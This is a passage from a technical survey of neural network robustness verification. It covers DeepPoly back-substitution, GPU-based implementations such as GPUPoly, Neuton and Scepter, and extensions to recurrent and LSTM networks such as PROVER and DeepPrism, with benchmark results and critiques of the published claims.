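They describe the precision as comparable to DeepPoly's except on the 9 × 200 network. That is fair for the two ConvBig networks, where the summaries roughly halve the time and lose few proofs, but too generous for ConvSuper at this radius, where they lose nearly two thirds of the proofs. On the 9 × 200 network, the summaries save about a tenth of the time and lose most of the proofs. Larger blocks would have been a better choice there, because with five layers per block BBPoly proved 37 images instead of 18 and was slightly faster.

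The method is more useful on the large residual networks, where DeepPoly did not finish any image within the three-hour limit. All three networks below were trained with DiffAI, and the radius is 8/255. The last column gives GPUPoly's rate at the same radius. This rate should equal DeepPoly's, but it was measured on a larger set of images, so the comparison is rough.

| Network | Block summaries, at most four steps | Summaries over the input | GPUPoly |
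|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 85% (67 min) | 88% (29 min) | 81% |
| ResNet18 | 63% (54 min) | 63% (16 min) | 72% |
| ResNet34 | 54% (42 min) | 56% (22 min) | 64% |

BBPoly's bounds are looser, so its higher rate on SkipNet18 must come from the choice of images. Differences of seven or eight points can therefore be due to chance, and the table shows no sign of a loss as large as the one on the 9 × 200 network. On the first ResNet18 image, summaries over the input also reduced peak memory from 20.6 to 11.4 GB.

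I doubt that DeepPoly needed all of the 41 hours it took on ResNet18. The original implementation runs full back-substitution for every neuron that feeds a ReLU, including the stable ones. On a DiffAI network, dropping the stable neurons from back-substitution would probably have saved much of the time without losing any precision.

Two experimental designs in the Neuton paper also give up precision for speed. ReuseCert stores the expressions that back-substitution produces and reuses them at later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks but proved only 53% of the properties on average, compared with DeepPoly's 74%. ZID uses DeepZ in the early layers, intervals in the middle and DeepPoly at the end. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network and proved 51%.

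### How many layers back is enough

Zhong and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps on eight networks and found that each additional step narrowed the output intervals by less than the one before. Despite these diminishing returns, a wider test found no moderate limit that worked everywhere.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues ran DeepPoly on all 32 of their networks with every depth limit p, from 0 to the full depth. At p = 0, the analysis never substitutes and uses the previous layer's concrete bounds directly. The smallest p at which the share of proved properties stopped rising ranged from 0 on some networks to the full depth on others. Where this p was below the full depth, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times faster without losing a proof.

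The paper is inconsistent about whether the training method predicts how deep back-substitution needs to go. The main text, which plots six networks, says that precision generally keeps improving with depth after standard training but levels off after PGD training. The appendix is the better guide because it covers all 32 networks, and it concludes that the training method doesn't predict where precision levels off. Each network was also tested at only one radius, and these radii ranged from 0.00004 to 0.2. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so a depth that is enough at one radius may be too shallow at a larger one.

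The depth therefore has to be chosen by testing on the network and radius in question. A verifier can also start with a small limit and rerun only the failures at full depth. This loses no proofs, because a proof at any depth is sound. With 34 layers of equal width, a failed first attempt at depth four adds 22% to the computation of a full run, while a successful one saves 78%. Debona, a tool described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), similarly tries a forward symbolic pass first and switches to the more computationally intensive backward analysis only if that fails.

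## Running back-substitution on GPUs

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of multiplications at once. This suits back-substitution, because all the neurons in a layer go through the same steps and don't need each other's results. Unlike a depth limit or a block summary, a GPU saves time without loosening the bounds, but memory is the main obstacle.

### One matrix product per layer

Back-substitution for a whole layer is a chain of matrix products. Let Mₖ hold the coefficients of the layer's current bounds in terms of an earlier layer k, with one row for each neuron being bounded. If Fₖ is the weight matrix that computes layer k from layer k − 1, one step back is

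Mₖ₋₁ = MₖFₖ.

Ordinary matrix multiplication works well for back-substitution through fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so most entries of Fₖ and Mₖ are zero. Storing these zeros takes a lot of memory in a large network such as VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. Its first two layers each have 64 channels of 224 × 224 positions, or 3.2 million neurons per layer. A dense matrix between them has about 10^13 entries, which take 41 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. With a 3 × 3 filter, each row has at most 3 · 3 · 64 = 576 nonzero entries, and storing only those takes 7.4 gigabytes for the whole matrix.

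Müller and colleagues report that GPU implementations built on standard matrix routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

### Dependence sets

GPUPoly stores only the coefficients that can be nonzero. The *first dependence set* of a neuron contains the neurons that feed directly into it. The second contains the neurons that feed directly into those, and so on. After m substitutions, the bound on a neuron can have nonzero coefficients only for neurons in its m-th dependence set.

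In a convolutional network, this set is a block that is W positions wide, W positions high and as deep as the layer has channels. Going back through a layer with filter size f and stride s (the distance between neighbouring windows) changes the width to

W′ = (W − 1)·s + f.

The formula holds because the last of the W windows starts (W − 1)·s positions after the first and is f positions wide.

Müller and colleagues' example starts from one neuron in a layer of 3 × 3 positions with two channels. Going backwards, the two earlier layers have 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 positions, also with two channels each, and the filters are 3 × 3 and then 2 × 2, with stride 1. The window of positions that the neuron depends on grows in width from 1 to (1 − 1)·1 + 3 = 3, and then to (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4. The bound therefore has at most 3·3·2 = 18 coefficients for the 50 neurons of the middle layer, and at most 4·4·2 = 32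 for the 72 neurons of the earliest one.

The neuron's position determines where the block is. Without padding, the block's first column is the neuron's column, counted from 0, times the product of the strides so far. GPUPoly therefore doesn't need to store an index with each coefficient, unlike the CPU version of DeepPoly. All the rows have blocks of the same size, so GPUPoly can pack them into a small dense matrix, the kind of data that GPUs process fastest.

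The saving shrinks as the substitution goes further back. With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, the window of positions that a neuron depends on widens by 2 per layer. After ten layers it is 21 wide and covers 43% of the positions in a 32 × 32 image. With stride 2, the window more than doubles in width at each layer, but the layers also get larger towards the input. Starting from a neuron in a 4 × 4 layer, the window is 3 wide in the 8 × 8 layer, 7 wide in the 16 × 16 layer and 15 wide in the 32 × 32 layer, which is 14%, 19% and 22% of the positions.

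To carry a row back through a convolution, GPUPoly takes each position (p, q) in the current block and each offset (i, j) in the filter. It multiplies the coefficients at (p, q) by the filter weights at (i, j), sums over the channels, and adds the result to the entry at (p·s + i, q·s + j) in the new block. This operation is a transposed convolution, which training software also uses to carry gradients backwards. GPUPoly does this for all rows in parallel.

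The paper's pseudocode sets each new entry to zero inside the loops over positions and offsets, so wherever windows overlap, only the last contribution would remain. An implementation should set the entries to zero before the loops instead.

### Residual branches and limited memory

In a residual network, a layer's output can go through two branches whose outputs the network later adds. Going backwards, GPUPoly reaches this addition first. It substitutes through each branch separately and adds the two sets of coefficients, neuron by neuron, at the layer where the branches split. If one branch gives a neuron the coefficient 0.5 and the other gives it −0.3, the substitution continues with 0.2, so treating the branches separately loses nothing. The blocks from the two branches can differ in size, so GPUPoly has to line them up before adding. For instance, a branch with two 3 × 3 convolutions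 gives a block of width 5, while a branch that copies its input gives a block of width 1.

Even compact matrices can exceed the GPU's memory. The rows don't interact, so GPUPoly can process them in chunks that fit and get the same bounds.

When GPUPoly drops the rows of stable neurons, its thousands of threads must use consistent new positions for the remaining rows. Each thread marks its row with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and a running total of the marks before each kept row gives that row's new position. With marks 1, 0, 1, 1, the kept rows move to positions 0, 1 and 2.

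### GPUPoly's results in 2021

Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on an NVIDIA Tesla V100 with 16 GB of memory, and the CPU version of DeepPoly on a 14-core Intel Xeon. Both proved the same properties. These are the median times per image:

| Network | Training | DeepPoly, CPU | GPUPoly | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
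| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The paper's text gives the range as 190 to 68,000, but the smallest ratio in its own table is about 920.

The largest speedups, on the DiffAI networks, come partly from skipping work. These networks have few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly skips nearly all the back-substitution, while the CPU version does it in full. The ratios of 920 to 1,900 on the ordinary networks are therefore a better guide to what the GPU and the compact storage contribute. On a conference poster, Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly has the same running time as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks. They presumably mean DeepPoly's algorithm on the same GPU, since the paper has no CPU times for those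 networks.

The best-known result is GPUPoly's median time of 34.5 milliseconds on ResNet34, a residual network with 34 layers and almost a million neurons. This network was also trained with DiffAI, which made it easy to analyse but greatly reduced its accuracy. It classified only 356 of 1,000 test images correctly. At radius 8/255, GPUPoly proved robustness for 229 of those 356, and CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers, proved it for 126.

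On the MNIST ConvBig network at radius 0.3, GPUPoly verified 8,809 of 9,703 images and CROWN-IBP verified 5,312. CROWN-IBP needed 0.22 milliseconds per image, so the additional 3,497 proofs cost about a third of a millisecond per image. (In 2019, DeepPoly proved only 43% of properties on a ConvBig network at this radius. The analysis has the same precision, so the difference must come from the networks or the images.)

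### Neuton: from a specification to tensor code

GPUPoly's speed depends on routines written by hand for one analysis, so changing the analysis means rewriting them. Neuton (2025) instead generates the code from a ConstraintFlow specification, which describes how to bound a single neuron. The generated program handles whole layers as tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions).

The translation has to supply steps that the specification leaves out, such as aligning a vector with a matrix before multiplying them. For example, multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix of ones elementwise by the vector (1, 2) gives the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2) if the vector is matched to the columns, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) if it is matched to the rows. Both versions run without an error, but only one matches the specification, and the other could make the bounds unsound. Neuton chooses the right alignment by recording what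 each dimension stands for and how many times it would have to be repeated.

A literal translation would also waste memory. It would substitute bounds into m expressions over n neurons by copying both tensors into an array of m × n × n entries, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up along one dimension. For a layer of 500 neurons in a network of 3,000, the array would have 4.5 billion entries and the result 1.5 million. Neuton detects this pattern and replaces it with a matrix product.

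The rule for choosing between lower and upper bounds, "use L if the coefficient is positive, otherwise U", isn't a product, so it also has to be rewritten. Neuton sets b to 1 if the coefficient is positive and 0 otherwise, then computes b·L + (1 − b)·U.

For the zeros, Neuton stores each tensor as a set of blocks that match the network's layers. The type of block depends on where the coefficients come from:

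- A fully connected layer gives a dense block.
- A ReLU layer gives a diagonal block, which stores one number per neuron.
- A convolution gives a stencil block, which stores the filter once for all positions.
- Back-substitution through a convolution gives a window block, in which each row has its own numbers but only inside its window.

Entries outside the blocks share a default value, which can be infinite for bounds that the analysis hasn't computed yet.

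Singh and colleagues tested Neuton on 32 networks, using four CPU cores. Running DeepPoly, Neuton was on average 13.3 times faster than ERAN and 7.5 times faster than IVAN, but ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA. Across all eight analyses tested, switching off the block format made Neuton 11.1 times slower on average, and switching off the rewrites as well made it 30.1 times slower. Without the block format, it also used 8.6 times as much memory on six representative networks.

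Neuton is more flexible than auto_LiRPA but runs DeepPoly somewhat more slowly. A user can try a new analysis by writing a few dozen lines of code.

### Scepter: working out the structure in advance

Neuton's programs determine during each run which blocks to multiply and what type of block the result is. The CPU does this between the GPU's calculations, so the GPU often has to wait. Scepter, from November 2026, does it once for each network architecture.

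A small network illustrates why this is possible. It has seven inputs x₀ to x₆, a convolution with filter (v₀, v₁, v₂) that produces five values, a ReLU on each of them, and a second convolution with filter (w₀, w₁, w₂) that produces three outputs. The stride is 1 and there are no biases. If the weights w are nonnegative, a lower bound on the outputs needs only the lower slopes λ₀ to λ₄ of the ReLUs. For the first output, back-substitution gives these coefficients:

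| Input | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| x₀ | w₀λ₀v₀ |
| x₁ | w₀λ₀v₁ + w₁λ₁v₀ |
| x₂ | w₀λ₀v₂ + w₁λ₁v₁ + w₂λ₂v₀ |
| x₃ | w₁λ₁v₂ + w₂λ₂v₁ |
| x₄ | w₂λ₂v₂ |

The window has grown from 3 to (3 − 1)·1 + 3 = 5, by the same formula as GPUPoly's dependence sets. Before the ReLU step, storing the block takes only three numbers, because all three outputs share the same three filter weights. The ReLU step multiplies each weight by a different slope, so the block then takes nine numbers, and the last step increases this to 15.

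These sizes don't depend on the weights or the input region. For example, if every filter weight is 1 and the slopes are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the first output's coefficients are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 for x₀ to x₄, and the second output's are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 for x₁ to x₅. Another input region would change the slopes and the coefficients, but not the windows. Scepter still keeps a place for the coefficient that is 0 here, since it may be nonzero for another region.

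Scepter therefore runs the analysis once without any numbers. It tracks only the position, type and size of each block, and records the calculations that a real run will need. The result is a fixed list of tensor operations, which PyTorch's compiler can combine and speed up further. The list works for any weights and any input region, as long as the analysis, the architecture, the input shape and the number of inputs per batch stay the same.

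Some of Neuton's decisions do depend on numbers. For instance, its back-substitution loop looks for neurons that still have a nonzero coefficient. Scepter instead follows the network's connections and substitutes for every neuron that could have a nonzero coefficient. The extra substitutions multiply by zero, so they don't change the bounds. Singh and colleagues prove that the specialized program computes the same bounds as the original in exact arithmetic, but the proof doesn't cover rounding.

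For large networks, Scepter also divides the rows into groups, much like GPUPoly's chunks. It computes one group's bounds and frees the memory before starting the next.

On ten networks, working out the structure in advance made Neuton's DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and compiling the result made it another 1.8 times faster. Compiling Neuton's original programs made them at least 2.2 times slower, because the compiler had to split them into hundreds of pieces at their decision points.

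### How much faster Scepter is

Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 44 networks, using an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. For DeepPoly, Scepter was on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly. Each average includes only the networks that both Scepter and the other tool finished.

Of the 44 networks, 28 are small, with fewer than 10,000 neurons. The advantage over auto_LiRPA falls from 8.48 on the small networks to 1.95 on those with 100,000 to a million neurons, while the advantage over GPUPoly rises from 6.02 to 9.32. GPUPoly is at a disadvantage on small networks because it handles one image at a time while the other tools work in batches, but every tool processed the large networks one image at a time.

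The comparison with GPUPoly needs another qualification. The figure of 6.57 is for full back-substitution on every neuron, whereas GPUPoly's main advantage in 2021 was that it could skip the stable ones. Singh and colleagues test that version separately, under the name BoxPoly, and there Scepter's lead is 3.54. The choice between the two versions often matters more than the choice of tool:

| Network | Neurons | Back-substitution | GPUPoly | Scepter |
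|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (DiffAI) | 968,000 | full | 492 s | 45 s |
| | | skips stable neurons | 0.41 s | 0.30 s |
| ResNet18 (PGD) | 558,000 | full | 99 s | 8.4 s |
| | | skips stable neurons | 36 s | 5.0 s |
| ResNet50 (PGD) | 2.94 million | full | not completed | 190 s |
| | | skips stable neurons | 664 s | 99 s |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | full | not completed | 909 s |
| | | skips stable neurons | not completed | 509 s |

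On ResNet34, skipping stable neurons makes GPUPoly 1,200 times faster, while switching from GPUPoly to Scepter with full back-substitution gains a factor of 11. (GPUPoly's time of 0.41 seconds is also 12 times its own published median, despite a newer GPU and a smaller radius. The two papers may measure different things, so it is safer not to mix their times.)

Singh and colleagues' main claim for Scepter is that it completes DeepPoly on ResNet50 and VGG-16, while none of the other DeepPoly implementations they tested completes either one. The table shows that this is correct for full back-substitution, but that GPUPoly also finishes ResNet50 when it skips the stable neurons, which normally doesn't change the final bounds. None of the other tools completes VGG-16, with or without skipping stable neurons.

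### More proofs from faster splitting

Scepter suits input splitting because the same specialized program works for every box. Singh and colleagues compared Scepter with auto_LiRPA by using each to compute the DeepPoly bounds in the same splitting procedure. They tested 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, allowing 25 seconds for each property.

Scepter solved all 80 properties, each within 19 seconds, and auto_LiRPA solved 12. Scepter proved the other 68, on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second, 5.42 times as many as auto_LiRPA.

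A longer time limit could have closed most of the gap in proofs, because auto_LiRPA, at its measured speed, would probably have needed less than two minutes for even the slowest property. On a second benchmark of 36 safety problems, with 100 seconds for each, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA 32, but Scepter was 3.37 times faster on the problems both solved.

### Proofs on the largest networks

DeepPoly can finish analyzing VGG-16 and still return a negative lower bound, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" ResNet50 and VGG-16, but the main text and benchmark tables give only running times for these networks, not how many properties were proved.

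The radii were also tiny, at 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The radii are then about a hundredth and a fiftieth of a level, so neither region contains any 8-bit image except the original. A proof at such a radius could still cover small disturbances that arise after the image has been converted to real numbers.

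Proofs at these radii are plausible because GPUPoly proved robustness for 648 of 823 images on a PGD-trained ResNet18 at radius 1/500, which is 50 times the radius used for ResNet50. Still, the largest network for which these papers report a number of proofs is GPUPoly's ResNet34 from 2021, where it proved robustness for 229 images at radius 8/255.

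## Applying back-substitution to recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the sound frames of a spoken word, one item at a time. It keeps a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, and updates it at each step from the previous state and the new input:

hₜ = φ(W_h hₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b).

The weights are the same at every step, and φ is usually tanh or ReLU. After the last step, an affine layer turns the hidden state into class scores. DeepPoly can't analyse this loop directly, because it needs a fixed order in which each neuron depends only on earlier ones.

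### Unrolling the loop

If the sequence has a known length T, the loop can be *unrolled* into T copies of the update, applied one after another. The result is a feedforward network with T layers that share their weights. The only difference from an ordinary feedforward network is that a new part of the input enters at every layer.

Back-substitution then runs backwards through time. Let the row vector a hold the coefficients that remain after the usual substitution for φ at step t. Replacing φ's input by its formula then gives

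aW_h hₜ₋₁ + aWₓxₜ + constants.

The term in xₜ stays until the end, because xₜ is an input. The next substitution replaces hₜ₋₁, and the process repeats back to the start of the sequence. Each time step adds a layer, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

### Why longer sequences give looser bounds

A small example shows how the error builds up. Let each xₜ range over [−1, 1], let s₀ = 0, and let the hidden state have two neurons with the average sₜ:

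- pₜ = ReLU(w·sₜ₋₁ + xₜ) and qₜ = ReLU(w·sₜ₋₁ − xₜ)
- sₜ = (pₜ + qₜ)/2

The number w sets how strongly each state depends on the previous one. When w = 1, the inputs of p₂ and q₂ both lie in [−1, 1.5], so their upper lines have slope 0.6. Substituting these lines into s₂ cancels the x₂ terms and gives s₂ ≤ 0.6(s₁ + 1). One step further back, the x₁ terms also cancel and s₁ ≤ 0.5, so back-substitution gives s₂ ≤ 0.9, whereas the true maximum is 0.75.

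If B is the upper bound after one step, the upper bound after the next step is wB + 1/(wB + 2), while the true maximum goes from M to (wM + 1)/2.

| Steps | True maximum, w = 1 | Bound, w = 1 | True maximum, w = 0.5 | Bound, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.245 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.998 | 0.667 | 0.828 |

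With w = 1, the true value never passes 1, but the bound grows without limit because each step relaxes its ReLUs over an interval that earlier relaxations have already widened. With w = 0.5, the effect of old errors decays as fast as the effect of old inputs, and the bound settles about 24% above the true value.

Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) studied 100 tanh networks trained to predict water levels in connected tanks, with a training penalty that keeps the recurrence stable. They used a different relaxation, which bounds how fast the output can change. For one step, their bound was less than 1% above the largest value a search found. Over longer sequences, the gap widened and then levelled off at about 30%.

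Without such a penalty the loss can be much larger. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) built the first verifier to give guarantees for RNNs by propagating linear bounds. They cut MNIST images into 4, 7 or 14 slices and fed these to the network in order. The table compares the average L∞ radius that POPQORN certified with the average size of the attacks they found. The last two columns are for an LSTM, a more complex recurrent network.

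| Slices | RNN, 64 neurons: certified | Attack | LSTM, 32 units: certified | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0219 | 0.296 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.266 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0087 | 0.327 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The certified radius falls by half or more, while the perturbation needed for a successful attack stays about the same or grows slightly. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from looseness in the analysis, though the attacks may also get weaker on longer sequences.

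### The LSTM cell and its products

A plain RNN has trouble retaining information over many steps. The *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the *cell state* c, and uses *gates* to control what enters and leaves it. At each step, four affine functions of xₜ and hₜ₋₁ feed the gates:

- the forget gate fₜ, input gate iₜ and output gate oₜ, each of which applies the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)
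- the candidate gₜ, which applies tanh

The cell then updates its two states, entry by entry:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ and hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ).

A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so fₜ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, iₜ how much of the candidate is added, and oₜ how much of the cell state appears in the output.

DeepPoly already has bounding lines for sigmoid and tanh. Multiplication is harder because the product of two linear bounds isn't linear. Each LSTM unit needs three products per step: two of the form σ(x)·tanh(y) and one of the form σ(x)·y. Each product is a curved surface over the rectangle of possible (x, y), so the verifier needs one plane below the surface and another above it. Back-substitution then works as before, except that each product passes its coefficient to two earlier variables instead of one.

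Unlike the upper line for a ReLU, the best planes have no general formula. Ko and colleagues search for them by gradient descent, separately for every product, which is slow. On 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four slices and a day for those with 14. Cert-RNN, a 2021 successor, uses zonotopes instead. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds and ran at least 19 times faster.

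### How PROVER finds a plane

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built PROVER, which extends DeepPoly to LSTMs. For a lower plane Ax + By + C, it does the following:

1. Compute the rectangle of possible (x, y) by back-substitution.
2. Sample 100 points in it and solve a linear program for A, B and C. The plane must not exceed the product at any sampled point, and the total gap at those points should be as small as possible.
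3. Find the smallest value of the product minus the plane over the whole rectangle, and add it to C.

Step 2 alone isn't sound, because the plane can cut through the surface between samples. Step 3 fixes this, provided it finds the true minimum of the gap. A smooth function on a rectangle has its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along that edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior points come from a fourth-degree equation in σ(x). Deriving this equation again from the two slopes gives the same result. For σ(x)·y, any interior stationary point is a saddle, so only the edges and corners need checking.

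In the paper's example, one rectangle for σ(x)·tanh(y) has x in [0.4, 1.6] and y in [0.23, 0.77]. (The paper prints the second range as [−0.79, 0.62], which must be a misprint, since y reaches 0.77 and the paper's plane isn't a lower bound on the printed range.) Both variables are positive here, so the surface bends downwards in both x and y, and the gap between the surface and a plane below it is always smallest at a corner.

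Suppose the linear program returns 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.02. At the corner (0.4, 0.23) this plane has height 0.1418, but the product is only 0.1353. The difference, −0.0065, is the worst of the four corners, so step 3 lowers C to 0.0135. Ryou and colleagues print the rounded plane 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01, called plane A below, and a second one, 0.13x + 0.63y − 0.17, called plane B:

| Corner (x, y) | Product | Plane A | Plane B |
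|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.23) | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| (0.4, 0.77) | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.367 |
| (1.6, 0.23) | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| (1.6, 0.77) | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.523 |

Both planes are sound. The volume between the plane and the surface is also almost the same for each, because a plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre, and both are about 0.28 there, compared with only 0.135 for a constant lower bound. The linear program's objective is therefore almost the same for A and B, although A is much tighter at the bottom left corner and B at the top right.

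### Choosing among the planes

Which plane is better depends on the rest of the network, as does the best lower slope for a ReLU. PROVER therefore computes five candidates for each bound, one from samples over the whole rectangle and four from samples in the triangles that its diagonals cut off. It takes a weighted average of the five and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the back-substituted bound on the property.

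Soundness requires the shift in step 3 to cover the whole rectangle, as the paper's text specifies, because the formula for the triangles imposes the constraint only at points sampled inside each triangle. The weights must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. With weight 2 on A and −1 on B, the combination would be 0.237 at the first corner, well above the product. PROVER makes the weights positive by passing them through a softmax. Every set of weights tried during the search then gives a sound bound, so the search can stop as soon as the bound turns positive.

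In the paper's example, one LSTM cell takes a single input in [−1.2, 1.2], and the property is that its second output exceeds its first. With one plane per bound, the lower bound on the second output minus the first is −0.11. Learned weights of 31% on plane A and 69% on plane B, together with adjustments to the other bounds, raise this lower bound to 0.01, which proves the property. The true minimum of the difference is about 0.10.

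### What PROVER proved

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, using an LSTM that reads each image in seven slices. They perturbed one slice at a time and searched for the largest radius each method could certify. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice. All three methods did worst on the early slices, whose errors pass through the most steps. For the first slice, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with one plane and 348 seconds with learned weights, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

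Some of the improvement may come from how PROVER compares class scores, rather than from the planes. PROVER bounds the difference between two scores, which lets shared terms cancel, whereas POPQORN bounds each score separately and then compares the bounds.

With every slice perturbed at radius 0.01, these are the percentages proved among the first 100 correctly classified images:

| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | One plane | Learned weights | Time, learned weights |
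|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 s |

Adding layers worsens the results of the single-plane version but not those of the version with learned weights. Ryou and colleagues suggest this is because extra layers give the optimizer more planes to adjust. Adding slices worsens the results of both versions.

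The speech experiments were the first to certify realistic speech classifiers. They measure a perturbation in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so −80 dB means no sample changes by more than a ten-thousandth of that peak. Before a recording reaches the LSTM, a preprocessing stage squares its frequency components and takes logarithms, and PROVER bounds those steps with lines as well. On spoken digits averaging 14.7 frames, the single-plane version proved 86% of cases at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. With plain intervals for the preprocessing, these rates dropped to 61% and 20%.

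A classifier for 35 spoken commands was harder to verify. PROVER with learned weights proved 75% of cases at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Even at −100 dB, a disturbance changes each sample by at most a third of the smallest step in 16-bit audio, so the input region contains no other 16-bit recording. The largest network had four layers of 256 units and recognised physical activities from motion sensors. Verifying it took less time than verifying the speech networks because it has only six classes, and the search over weights runs once for each wrong class.

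### The truncated rectangular prism

The upper and lower planes, together with the four sides of the rectangle, enclose a box with slanted ends. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the planes by the shape of this box. Their tool, DeepPrism, solves one linear program for both planes. It minimizes a weighted sum of the box's height at its centre, which determines the volume, and a tilt term, which stands in for the surface area. The tilt term adds up the differences between each plane's height at its corners and its height at the centre. DeepPrism takes the program's constraints from sampled points, then applies PROVER's shift to make the planes sound.

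Lin and colleagues argue that earlier methods lose precision by fitting the two planes separately, but their own linear program gives the same planes whether it solves for them together or separately. No constraint contains both planes, and the objective is the sum of one term for the upper plane and one for the lower. The centre height also matches PROVER's objective once there are enough samples, so the new part is the tilt term.

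The weight in the printed objective is puzzling. Let α be the weight on height and 1 − α the weight on tilt, and let p and q be half the change in a lower plane's height across the rectangle in the x and y directions. The tilt term is then 4·max(|p|, |q|). A lower plane can't exceed the product where the product is smallest, so tilting raises its centre by at most |p| + |q|, which is at most 2·max(|p|, |q|). If α is 2/3 or less, tilting never improves the objective, and the best plane is flat. The paper uses 0.674, just above that threshold. On the rectangle worked out above, the printed objective gives roughly 0.044x + 0.098y + 0.095, whose height at the centre is 0.19, compared with 0.28 for plane A. The printed formula gives a looser bound here, and it's hard to see how it produces the paper's results. The released code may scale the terms differently, so anyone reimplementing the method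 should check it.

The reported gains on MNIST are large. At radius 0.012 with one plane per bound, the numbers proved out of 100 were:

| Slices | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

RNN-Guard is a 2023 method based on a variant of zonotopes. DeepPrism took at most about 20% longer per image than PROVER. It led PROVER by at most 3 points on the two speech datasets and by 1 to 11 points on film reviews.

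Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two tools mostly disappears when both learn weights over several planes. How they divide the rectangle then matters more. On the two-layer network at radius 0.014, DeepPrism proved 72 images with PROVER's four triangles, 93 with four smaller rectangles and 96 with sixteen. It took 39 seconds per image with sixteen rectangles, compared with 17 with the triangles. PROVER could adopt the same subdivision, so this may be the paper's most useful result.

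### Optimized bounds and splitting

PROVER was no longer the strongest baseline by then. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) had compared PROVER with α,β-CROWN on the seven-slice LSTM, the hardest in PROVER's main experiments. At radius 0.01, PROVER proved 63 of 100 images robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 82 without splitting and 84 with it. Attacks left 98 images that could still be robust. Most of the improvement therefore came from better optimized bounds. Lin and colleagues don't compare DeepPrism with α,β-CROWN.

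Splitting a sigmoid, tanh or product doesn't make it linear, and the best place to split isn't necessarily zero. Shi and colleagues compute good split points in advance for many possible intervals and store them in a table, which took about 13 minutes for an LSTM. Splitting a cell state tightens two relaxations, because the cell state feeds both a tanh and the next step's product. After removing the easy images, they tested two CIFAR-10 LSTMs and found that splitting raised the number of proofs out of 100 from 16 to 20 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other.

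The choice of which neuron to split also depends on the time step, because an early split tightens the bounds at every later step. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start from POPQORN's bounds, rank the unstable neurons by their estimated influence on the correct class's score, keep the top five and split the earliest first. For each input, they raise the radius in steps of 0.001 until the analysis without splitting fails, then test whether splitting can prove robustness at that radius.

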